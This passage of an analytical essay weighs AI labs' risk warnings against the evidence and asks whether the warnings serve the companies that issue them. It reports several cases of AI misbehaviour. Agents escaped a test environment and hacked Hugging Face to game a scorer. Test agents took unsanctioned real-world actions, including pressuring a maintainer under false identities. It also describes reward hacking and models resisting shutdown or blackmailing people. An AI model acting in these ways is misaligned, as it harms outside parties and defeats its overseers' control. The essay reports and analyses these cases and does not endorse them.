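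The administration overruled Anthropic within a day when officials feared that foreigners would misuse Fable, but when the labs' own agents escaped, Trump asked the labs to police themselves. This suggests that officials take cyber risk more seriously than loss of control. The dispute over cyber risk is therefore mostly about who may act. Officials seem to doubt that loss of control is a serious risk, or at least doubt it enough to leave it to companies whose leaders have asked for binding rules.

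## How well the warnings have matched the evidence

The labs have mostly been right about what their models can do, but less often right about the harm those capabilities would cause. Several of their most alarming forecasts are too recent to judge.

Nearly all of the warnings contain the word "could", which makes them hard to score. If a lab writes that a model could help criminals break into banks, the claim is true as soon as the model has that ability, though many readers will take it as a prediction of bank robberies. The verdicts here therefore separate an ability from the damage it might do. A claim is still open if its deadline has not passed or if nobody has run the test that would settle it. Anthropic gets more verdicts than its rivals because Dario Amodei has put dates on more of his warnings than the other leaders discussed so far have.

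### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but released only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. OpenAI released larger versions in stages. When it published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

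OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was not borne out, and critics have treated the episode as a false alarm ever since. The delay may have prevented some misuse, but it can't explain why so little followed the full release. OpenAI overestimated the model, but the kind of misuse it warned about, such as spam and propaganda written by AI, did become common a few years later, when models were much more fluent.

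### Mythos Preview and cyberattacks

OpenAI had to guess how strangers would use fluent text. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview is easier to check, because testers can give the model a network to attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of April 7, contains three main claims:

- AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities".
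- Mythos Preview had turned up thousands of serious flaws, with at least one in each of the major operating systems and browsers.
- Such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and the consequences could be severe.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve puzzles of that difficulty before April 2025.

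AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. This is weak evidence of improvement, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time by chance. The newer version also took over a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence because the April version had failed to do so.

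Nobody was defending AISI's test networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI also did not compare the model with a range of human hackers, so Anthropic's claim about "all but the most skilled humans" is plausible but unproven.

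Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities depends partly on extrapolation. In a later update, Anthropic wrote that Mythos had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found in open-source software as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real flaws, but the reviewers confirmed only 1,094, or 62%, as high or critical. If the unchecked findings were confirmed at the same rate, the total would be nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. This figure excludes flaws in Anthropic's partners' software.

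In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) complains that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. An unpatched flaw can still be real, and publishing its details would help attackers. But withholding them leaves outsiders dependent on Anthropic's summary.

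His claim about other models fits poorly with AISI's April results, in which Mythos was clearly ahead. However, AISI used simulated networks and did not measure how well models find flaws in real software. His claim had more support by May, when AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had taken over the 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as Mythos had in April. That result also bears out Anthropic's forecast that the ability would spread, at least to another leading lab.

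Some evidence suggests that criminals are benefiting too. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* cites an allegation by the security company CrowdStrike that a hacker used Chinese models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The alleged theft is serious but much smaller than the damage to economies and national security that Anthropic feared, so it does not settle whether this part of the warning was right.

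An earlier experiment suggests that unskilled people gained less from AI than the warnings might imply. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, set hacking challenges for 157 participants and gave half of them access to AI. In most comparisons, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Half of the participants with AI also had requests refused.

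The experiment ended in January 2026 and used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Its results don't contradict AISI's, because a novice carrying out a model's advice may fail at a task that a newer model would complete on its own.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In June Amodei wrote that after cyber and biological risks, "serious AI autonomy risks may not be far behind". The next month, while OpenAI was testing its models on hacking puzzles, some of them possibly unsolvable, agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

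The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed a limited amount of private data, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or interrupt any service.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the investigators identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

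In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they were attacking to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many news reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the agents could already produce answers without solving the puzzles properly. Tricking a scorer is a much smaller aim than taking over the world. Still, hundreds of agents broke into a company that had nothing to do with their task in order to get a test score.

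AISI had a similar problem in its own tests. In August, its *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

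The two actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol occurred in one of its 35 runs. The other nine runs with such actions were among Mythos 5's 43, a rate of about one in five. This rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because some agents reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left. AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it cannot yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

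Some researchers blame people rather than the AI agents. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that OpenAI's agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that security was extremely lax, according to ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the attack an example of negligence.

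AISI accepts part of the blame for its own incident. It had mistakenly led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task by permitted means. But other agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed.

Negligence can explain how OpenAI's agents reached the outside world, but not why they attacked anyone there. Better security would have stopped them, but they would not have needed stopping if they had reliably pursued their developers' goals. If training rewarded the agents for behaving this way, as Misra suggests, this was the kind of alignment failure the labs warn about.

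The warning that AI agents would exceed their instructions has therefore proved correct. The stronger warning, that people might permanently lose control of AI, remains unresolved. People stopped the agents in both incidents, though OpenAI took about a week to notice what its agents had done.

### Biology

In March 2025 Amodei said at the CFR event that Anthropic's models might reach a new level of danger that year, at which an unskilled person could do work with biological weapons that then required something like a PhD in virology. Without safeguards, he said, the number of people capable of such destruction could rise from tens of thousands to tens of millions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it had reserved for this level. It applied them as a precaution, without having established that the model was that dangerous.

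In a laboratory study published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices carry out biology tasks. They gave 153 novices a series of tasks and let some of them use mid-2025 AI models, while the others had only the internet. The AI group had no significant advantage, with about 5% completing the main sequence of tasks compared with about 7% of the internet group.

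This is good evidence against the forecast for 2025, because the people Amodei was worried about would have to succeed at laboratory work, not just answer exam questions correctly. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who might need advice on only one difficult step.

Most importantly, the trial did not cover newer models, and its result could become outdated quickly. In about a year, models went from solving none of AISI's hardest hacking puzzles to solving 73% of them. Biology may not follow the same course, because a novice still has to do the physical work. It is not yet clear whether Amodei was right to say in June 2026 that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks.

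### Jobs and code

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030, so this forecast is also unresolved.

The early evidence is consistent with the effect he warned of, but on a far smaller scale. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. The 19% gap doesn't measure how many jobs AI has eliminated, because employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer young people in those fields, and some of those people may have found other work.

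Amodei's forecast about programming had an earlier deadline. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. That was eight months after September 2025, the latest date he gave for 90%, at a company that probably uses Claude more than most. The forecast therefore did not come true on time, although 80% is a very large share.

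He had also said in March that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive until it could do that work too. So even by his reasoning, a high share of AI-written code is weak evidence of job losses.

### Self-improvement

*When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, was mainly about self-improvement. CFR called its publication arguably the most important development in a month when the company was also fighting export controls. In September Amodei went further, claiming that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer.

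Anthropic's own assessment was more restrained and found no sustained doubling of its research pace. Both statements can be true if "drastically" means less than twice as fast, but a reader of the essay would probably not have guessed that.

AISI's measurements show that progress was already fast before the summer. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. On METR's broader software tasks, by contrast, the doubling time had been fairly steady at about 4.2 months since late 2024. Both series stop in May, so they can't be used to test a claim about the summer.

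METR's November estimate gives Amodei more support. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, and AI accounted for 80% of the speedup, then AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The claim that AI is speeding up AI research therefore holds at Anthropic, subject to the evidence the company redacted. It is still unclear whether this will lead to systems that improve themselves without human involvement.

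### The botnet forecast

Amodei's most specific forecast is also from September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked machines under an attacker's control). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. For comparison, Anthropic estimated in its Glasswing announcement that all cybercrime costs around $500 billion a year.

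The period runs from March to September 2027. If no such attack has happened by then, the forecast won't necessarily have been wrong, because Amodei wrote about what a swarm "could be capable of". The test would be whether the best models of 2027 can compromise well-defended networks on a large scale and keep control of them. AISI could not establish whether Mythos can do this.

Security experts disagree about how plausible this is. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how it would happen.

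Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, objected more specifically that a swarm of AI agents needs a model and a lot of computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked other people's machines. The provider of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and somebody has to pay for the chips to run an open model. One possible answer comes from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He told ETV Bharat that an AI system could arrange to run on an outside cloud provider's hardware. It would still have to pay for that hardware or steal access to it, and the provider could shut it down.

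Amodei's damage estimate is easier to defend than his picture of a takeover. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to do many billions of dollars in damage. This is believable because one security company's faulty update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, without anyone controlling the internet.

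Many people in the industry seem to share Amodei's timetable. Entrepreneur, citing Axios, reported in October that insiders at AI companies expected a catastrophic AI event within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack. These insiders know the unreleased models better than outsiders do, but they also talk to one another and read Amodei's essays, so their agreement does not independently confirm his timetable.

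Failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November prompted speculation that the attack had begun. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence, but he himself was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. These failures are not evidence for the forecast. Investigators and the companies have blamed technical faults, including a router installation and a software bug, IBTimes UK reports.

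| Date | Claim | Evidence since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | People might use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Not borne out for GPT-2 |
| Mar 2025 | AI might let an unskilled person do a virologist's work that year | 153 novices gained no significant advantage from mid-2025 models | Not borne out for 2025; still open for newer models |
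| Mar 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Not borne out on time |
| May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | Lower employment among young workers in exposed jobs, but no widespread displacement | Still open until May 2030 |
| Apr 2026 | AI can out-hack all but the most skilled humans | Mythos took over an undefended 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10 | Borne out for weakly defended systems; still open for others |
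| Apr 2026 | Such abilities will soon spread, with possibly severe consequences | GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's April result by May | Borne out for the spread; still open for the consequences |
| Jun 2026 | Serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far off | The Hugging Face attack; unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs | Borne out for agents exceeding instructions; still open for lasting loss of control |
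| Sept 2026 | AI is making AI development drastically faster | METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed | Borne out at Anthropic; still open for full self-improvement |
| Sept 2026 | A swarm could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | No such attack by the end of November | Still open until September 2027 |

### The "normal technology" reading

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have an explanation for why AI's abilities arrive sooner than the harm. They argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, which can transform society but takes decades to do so. They also argued that people can keep control of it without drastic policies.

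In their account, after a new AI method is invented, companies must still build useful products with it, and people and organisations must change how they work in order to use them. This takes longest where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of software for detecting sepsis, which performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. They also point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of all working hours.

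If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we should expect Claude to write most of Anthropic's code long before AI eliminates half of entry-level office jobs. Their argument also explains why a model that breaks into an undefended test network does not immediately cause a financial crisis, since real companies have defenders who can use AI too. They therefore recommend making society more resilient to accidents and attacks. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating power.

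The July incidents are harder to fit into this account. Slow adoption protects people from a product that few have started to use, but the agents harmed Hugging Face from inside a lab, before OpenAI had released the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security would have contained the agents, which is roughly what Misra and Guerrero-Saade say. That reply is convincing for the July incidents, but it will remain so only if security improves at least as fast as the agents do.

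Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI would stop being a normal technology if developers soon built and deployed systems able to do nearly everything people can do. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether that will happen soon. On that question, Anthropic's doubled research pace is better evidence for the labs than anything in the labs' record on jobs or biology.

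## Whether the warnings serve the companies that issue them

If warnings about AI bring a lab customers or favourable laws, the lab has a reason to issue them even when they are false. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of doing so. He was replying on X to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had just published a speech about why AI frightens him.

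### Clark's speech and Sacks's accusation

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*, compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair. But people who look closely at AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He expected the technology to go further than almost anyone thought, and he was "deeply afraid" of it.

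Clark was afraid partly because of a problem he and Dario Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. A program trained on a boat-racing game never finished the race. It drove the boat in circles and kept setting it on fire, because that let it hit the same high-scoring barrel again and again. Clark thinks language models still have this problem, since they pursue what their training rewarded, which may differ from what people wanted. He was also afraid because AI had begun to help build its successors.

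He asked for little legislation. He wanted labs to listen to the public more, and he urged people to force the labs to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But he also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as describing a strategy.

Sacks replied that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Anthropic had been lobbying. In May, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that it was urging members of Congress to vote against a bill that would stop states from regulating AI. White House officials also resented that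 it had hired several people from the Biden administration. Still, "principally responsible" is a large exaggeration, because Albergotti counts 600 AI bills in 2024, of which 100 became law, and one company is unlikely to have been behind most of them.

Clark called the accusation "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Later that month Amodei published a longer reply. He pointed out that SB 53, the California disclosure law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also wrote that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers, so harming them would make no sense.

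This answers the complaint fairly well for start-ups that build products on Claude, but not for those that train their own models and compete with Anthropic. The exemption also doesn't help a rival whose revenue has just passed the $500 million threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that rival would spend 4% of its revenue on it, while Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was then $7 billion, would spend about 0.3%.

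### The charge in 2026

Put as strongly as possible, the charge is that a warning can pay in several ways at once:

- It advertises the product. A lab that tells the world its model can out-hack nearly everyone is also telling customers how capable the model is.
- It raises rivals' costs. Frightened legislators require tests and reports that a rich lab can afford more easily than a poor one. Sacks said in August that pre-release approval would become "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker.
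- It turns lawmakers against open-weight models, which compete with Claude. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column, argues that Anthropic's business depends on keeping models closed and expensive.

Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown can benefit whoever is ahead. In his September 13 post, which Townhall reprints, Sacks said that if the labs didn't slow down voluntarily, their campaign was either a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

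The advertising theory is most plausible for warnings about hacking, because some customers want a model that can find flaws in software. Few customers want a model that disobeys instructions, and Sacks himself wrote that the market punishes unpredictable models, so the theory can't easily explain why Anthropic publishes findings of disobedience in Claude.

Amodei denies wanting to ban open-weight models. He wants mandatory safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", Capital Brief reports. Both kinds of model would face the same requirement, but developers can monitor closed models for misuse, which could help those models pass. Anthropic would therefore gain from such a rule even if Amodei proposed it for good reasons.

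Sacks also told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier lab if he thought frontier AI would end humanity. He said Amodei should explain how to make AI safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. The objection would be a good one if Amodei thought disaster was certain, but he thinks careful developers can avoid it. Someone who believes that might well want to be one of those developers, though the belief is also convenient for a man who runs such a company.

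### When a motive matters

A warning can be true even if the company that issues it profits from it. When outsiders can test the warning, they can mostly ignore the company's motives. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and would have got the same results even if Anthropic had issued its warning purely to attract investors.

A lab's motives matter when people have to take its word, as they do about unreleased models and redacted evidence. They also matter because a lab can mislead people by publishing only the true findings that help it. A lab may also be right about a danger but recommend the remedy that hurts its rivals most, so its policy claims deserve more suspicion than its risk claims.

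Support for a warning can also look broader than it is if several of the people who repeat it depend on the same donor. Wilcox notes that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund a centre that places journalists in newsrooms to cover AI. But Wilcox gives no example of a story that the funding changed.

The same standard applies to the accusers. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI start-ups have their own reasons to prefer light regulation, but that doesn't make him wrong about Anthropic either.

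### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

The value of a warning depends on how often the lab would have given it anyway. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that some risk is high. If the lab warns whatever the facts, its warning leaves the chance at 30%. Now suppose the lab warns in 80% of cases where the risk is high and in 20% of cases where it is low. By Bayes' rule,

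P(high risk, given a warning) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

Silence from this lab would lower the chance to about 10%. A listener who can't tell which kind of lab is speaking, and thinks the two equally likely, should put the chance at about 39% after a warning.

So if Sacks is right that Anthropic would warn regardless, its warnings are not evidence that the risk is either high or low, and the listener should stay at 30%. Someone who goes from "self-serving" to "hoax", as President Trump did, needs some other reason.

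Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things. In their standard example, the truth is a number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the speaker wants the listener to act as if it were somewhat higher than it is.

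Suppose a lab wants the government to act as if the risk were 0.1 higher than it is. If officials believed the lab's exact figures, the lab would add 0.1 to each. Officials would learn to subtract, the lab would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. But the lab can still credibly report whether the risk is above or below 0.3. Officials would respond to "below" as if the risk were 0.15 and to "above" as if it were 0.65, the middle of each range. A lab that knows the risk is 0.25 wants a response of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "below". If the lab wanted officials to act as if the risk were at least 0.25 higher than it is, no message would convey anything.

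A biased lab can thus provide useful information, but only in rough terms. This is a reason to give more weight to a lab's statement that a danger is serious than to the exact odds or dates its staff give.

### What makes a signal costly

In 1973 Michael Spence showed how people can overcome this problem by making a sacrifice to gain credibility. His example was education. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but if a degree is easier for able people to get and too much trouble for everyone else, the employer can infer ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful. A sacrifice that was equally hard for both groups would be much less informative.

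Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, overlooks this difference. He believes Amodei is sincere and asks him to back a law that would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. That would be a real sacrifice for Anthropic. But someone who fears that terrorists will misuse published weights would have more reason to oppose the law than someone who only pretends to, so a refusal would not show whether Amodei means his warnings.

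A resignation is a better signal. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and warned that the AI race could threaten humanity by the end of the decade. He gave up his salary and any unvested shares about two months before the company sold stock to the public. Wilcox treats the warning as a publicity operation because a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day, but someone who wants to warn the public also has good reason to seek publicity.

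### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's defenders most naturally cite its refusal of the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause as a sacrifice. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. In February 2026, Anthropic's recent revenue projected over a full year was roughly $14 billion, according to Particle News, an aggregator. The contract was therefore at most about 0.7% of revenue. Many companies spend a larger share of revenue on advertising, so if Anthropic had risked only the contract, a cynical company might have made the same choice.

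It risked much more. Two days before Amodei publicly refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to cut Anthropic off from everyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Taken literally, the ban he then announced would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services to the military. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also depends on all three for computing infrastructure. It could hardly have trained or run Claude without them. Amodei may have expected Hegseth to back down or a court to stop him, so he presumably expected to lose less than the worst case, but it was still a dangerous gamble for the sake of good publicity.

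Anthropic did lose military business. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Yet Anthropic's revenue run rate rose to $47 billion by early June and to $81 billion by October 31. The company might have grown faster without the dispute, but it was not severely damaged. Its sincerity is better judged by what it could expect in February than by what happened later.

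A lab that truly fears its model will kill the wrong people will accept greater losses to refuse than a lab that only wants attention. Anthropic's refusal is therefore good evidence that it meant what it said about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It is much weaker evidence about Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover or his reasons for wanting a licensing regime, because the Pentagon did not punish Anthropic for either.

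Amodei also cites the revenue Anthropic gives up by not selling to Chinese-controlled companies. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) puts it at "several hundred million dollars", more than the whole Pentagon contract was worth. This sacrifice is harder to interpret, because the policy also keeps Claude from some of Anthropic's competitors.

### What Anthropic gained

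Downloads of Claude rose after the refusal, so the publicity brought in users. But it probably explains little of Anthropic's growth, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) attributes to demand for Claude, particularly its coding agent, Claude Code. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 in September. Companies that spend that much on a coding tool are presumably paying mainly for its performance.

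A reputation for caution is also valuable in itself. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely, and the company has presented itself as the careful lab ever since. In the document it gave investors, Anthropic warns that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand. The company therefore has a commercial reason to talk about safety, but also to be careful, since a serious accident would ruin its reputation.

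Clark and Amodei can't have invented the underlying worry to sell shares. When they wrote about the burning boat in 2016, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product. They acquired a financial interest later, which could still have influenced which remedies they favour.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Both sides of the regulatory dispute spend heavily on politics. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a network of political committees on the other side, opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

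This money is weak evidence of sincerity. A lab would pay to elect people who shared its concerns whether it believed its warnings or wanted its rivals regulated. In November 2026 Brockman and Sam Altman called for limits on how capable AI may become, even though Brockman had helped fund opponents of state regulation about a year earlier. He may have changed his mind, or he may want national rules and object only to state ones. Either way, his funding is not evidence that he would accept strict laws.

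TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had backed political groups and expected to continue. Anthropic also said this advocacy could expose it to government measures that its rivals would not face.

### The November share offering

On June 1 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share offering. It published the document in late October and priced its shares on November 18. News reports give very different amounts for the sale and the company's value, mostly because they count different things:

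| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | 980 million shares at $83 each |
| $107.3 billion | The same, plus $26 billion of shares sold privately to other companies |
| $1.1 trillion | The whole company at $83, counting only shares already issued |
| $1.5 trillion | The whole company at $83, including stock options and restricted stock |
| $1.3 trillion or $1.8 trillion | The same two methods at the first day's closing price of $97.17 |

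The first four figures come from Khaleej Times and the last row from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They are consistent, since raising $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion by 17% gives roughly the closing values. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion, and the rest went to existing shareholders, who sold 23.65 million of the shares. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) identifies the sellers as the company's seven founders.

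Forbes put Amodei's fortune at $19.8 billion at the offering price, according to Financial Express, and Clark's was about the same. Both have a large personal stake in what investors think of Anthropic. Whether the warnings served that interest depends on whether they would have raised or lowered the share price.

Some warnings could have raised Anthropic's valuation. Three days after submitting the draft, the company published *When AI builds itself*, which describes how much of Anthropic's work Claude already does. An investor could read it as a report of extraordinary progress. Amodei's September call for a slower pace is harder to explain as salesmanship, because he was asking for rules that could reduce Anthropic's growth when investors were about to value the company on how much they expected it to grow.

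He did not announce the delay in training the next model until November 30, eleven days after trading began, and a cynic might find that timing suspicious. But the founders had sold shares worth less than $2 billion and together still held about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price. If the delay hurt the share price, they would lose far more on the shares they kept than they had avoided losing on the shares they sold.

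### What Anthropic told investors

The risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic acknowledges in them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that models that help build their successors might pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

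The State of AI predicted that Anthropic's filing would replace talk of extinction with ordinary business risks such as lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation. The filing did mention extinction, but Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it did so only briefly and treated alignment mostly as a routine problem. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that in September an Anthropic researcher had put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The company did not have to adopt one employee's estimate, but his view is far more alarming than its filing.

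Mowshowitz also finds that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Yet Amodei has called full self-improvement dangerous. Both statements can be honest if the plan is to let Claude do more and more of the research while people stay in charge. But voters hear mainly that the process is dangerous, while investors hear mainly that it is necessary. Under such a plan, Anthropic would also decide where to stop short of full automation.

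Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the Pentagon's designation and Trump's order to stop using its models. It also warned that officials could repeat June's export restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). TuttoTech reports a broader warning that officials might single Anthropic out for its positions on AI safety, through investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in procurement and visa decisions. This supports the view that Anthropic's safety warnings cost it money, though "may experience" doesn't show that it has already lost much.

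### What securities law adds

A false statement to investors can cost a company a lot of money. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration document misstates a material fact or leaves out one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

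Other statements by a public company, including its chief executive's essays, can also lead to liability if they mislead investors about something material. For these statements, investors must show intent or recklessness. Exaggerating a model's abilities to raise the share price could be fraud, and so could hiding a safety failure to keep the price from falling. If Anthropic had already decided on the training delay when it sold its shares, for instance, buyers could argue that it should have told them.

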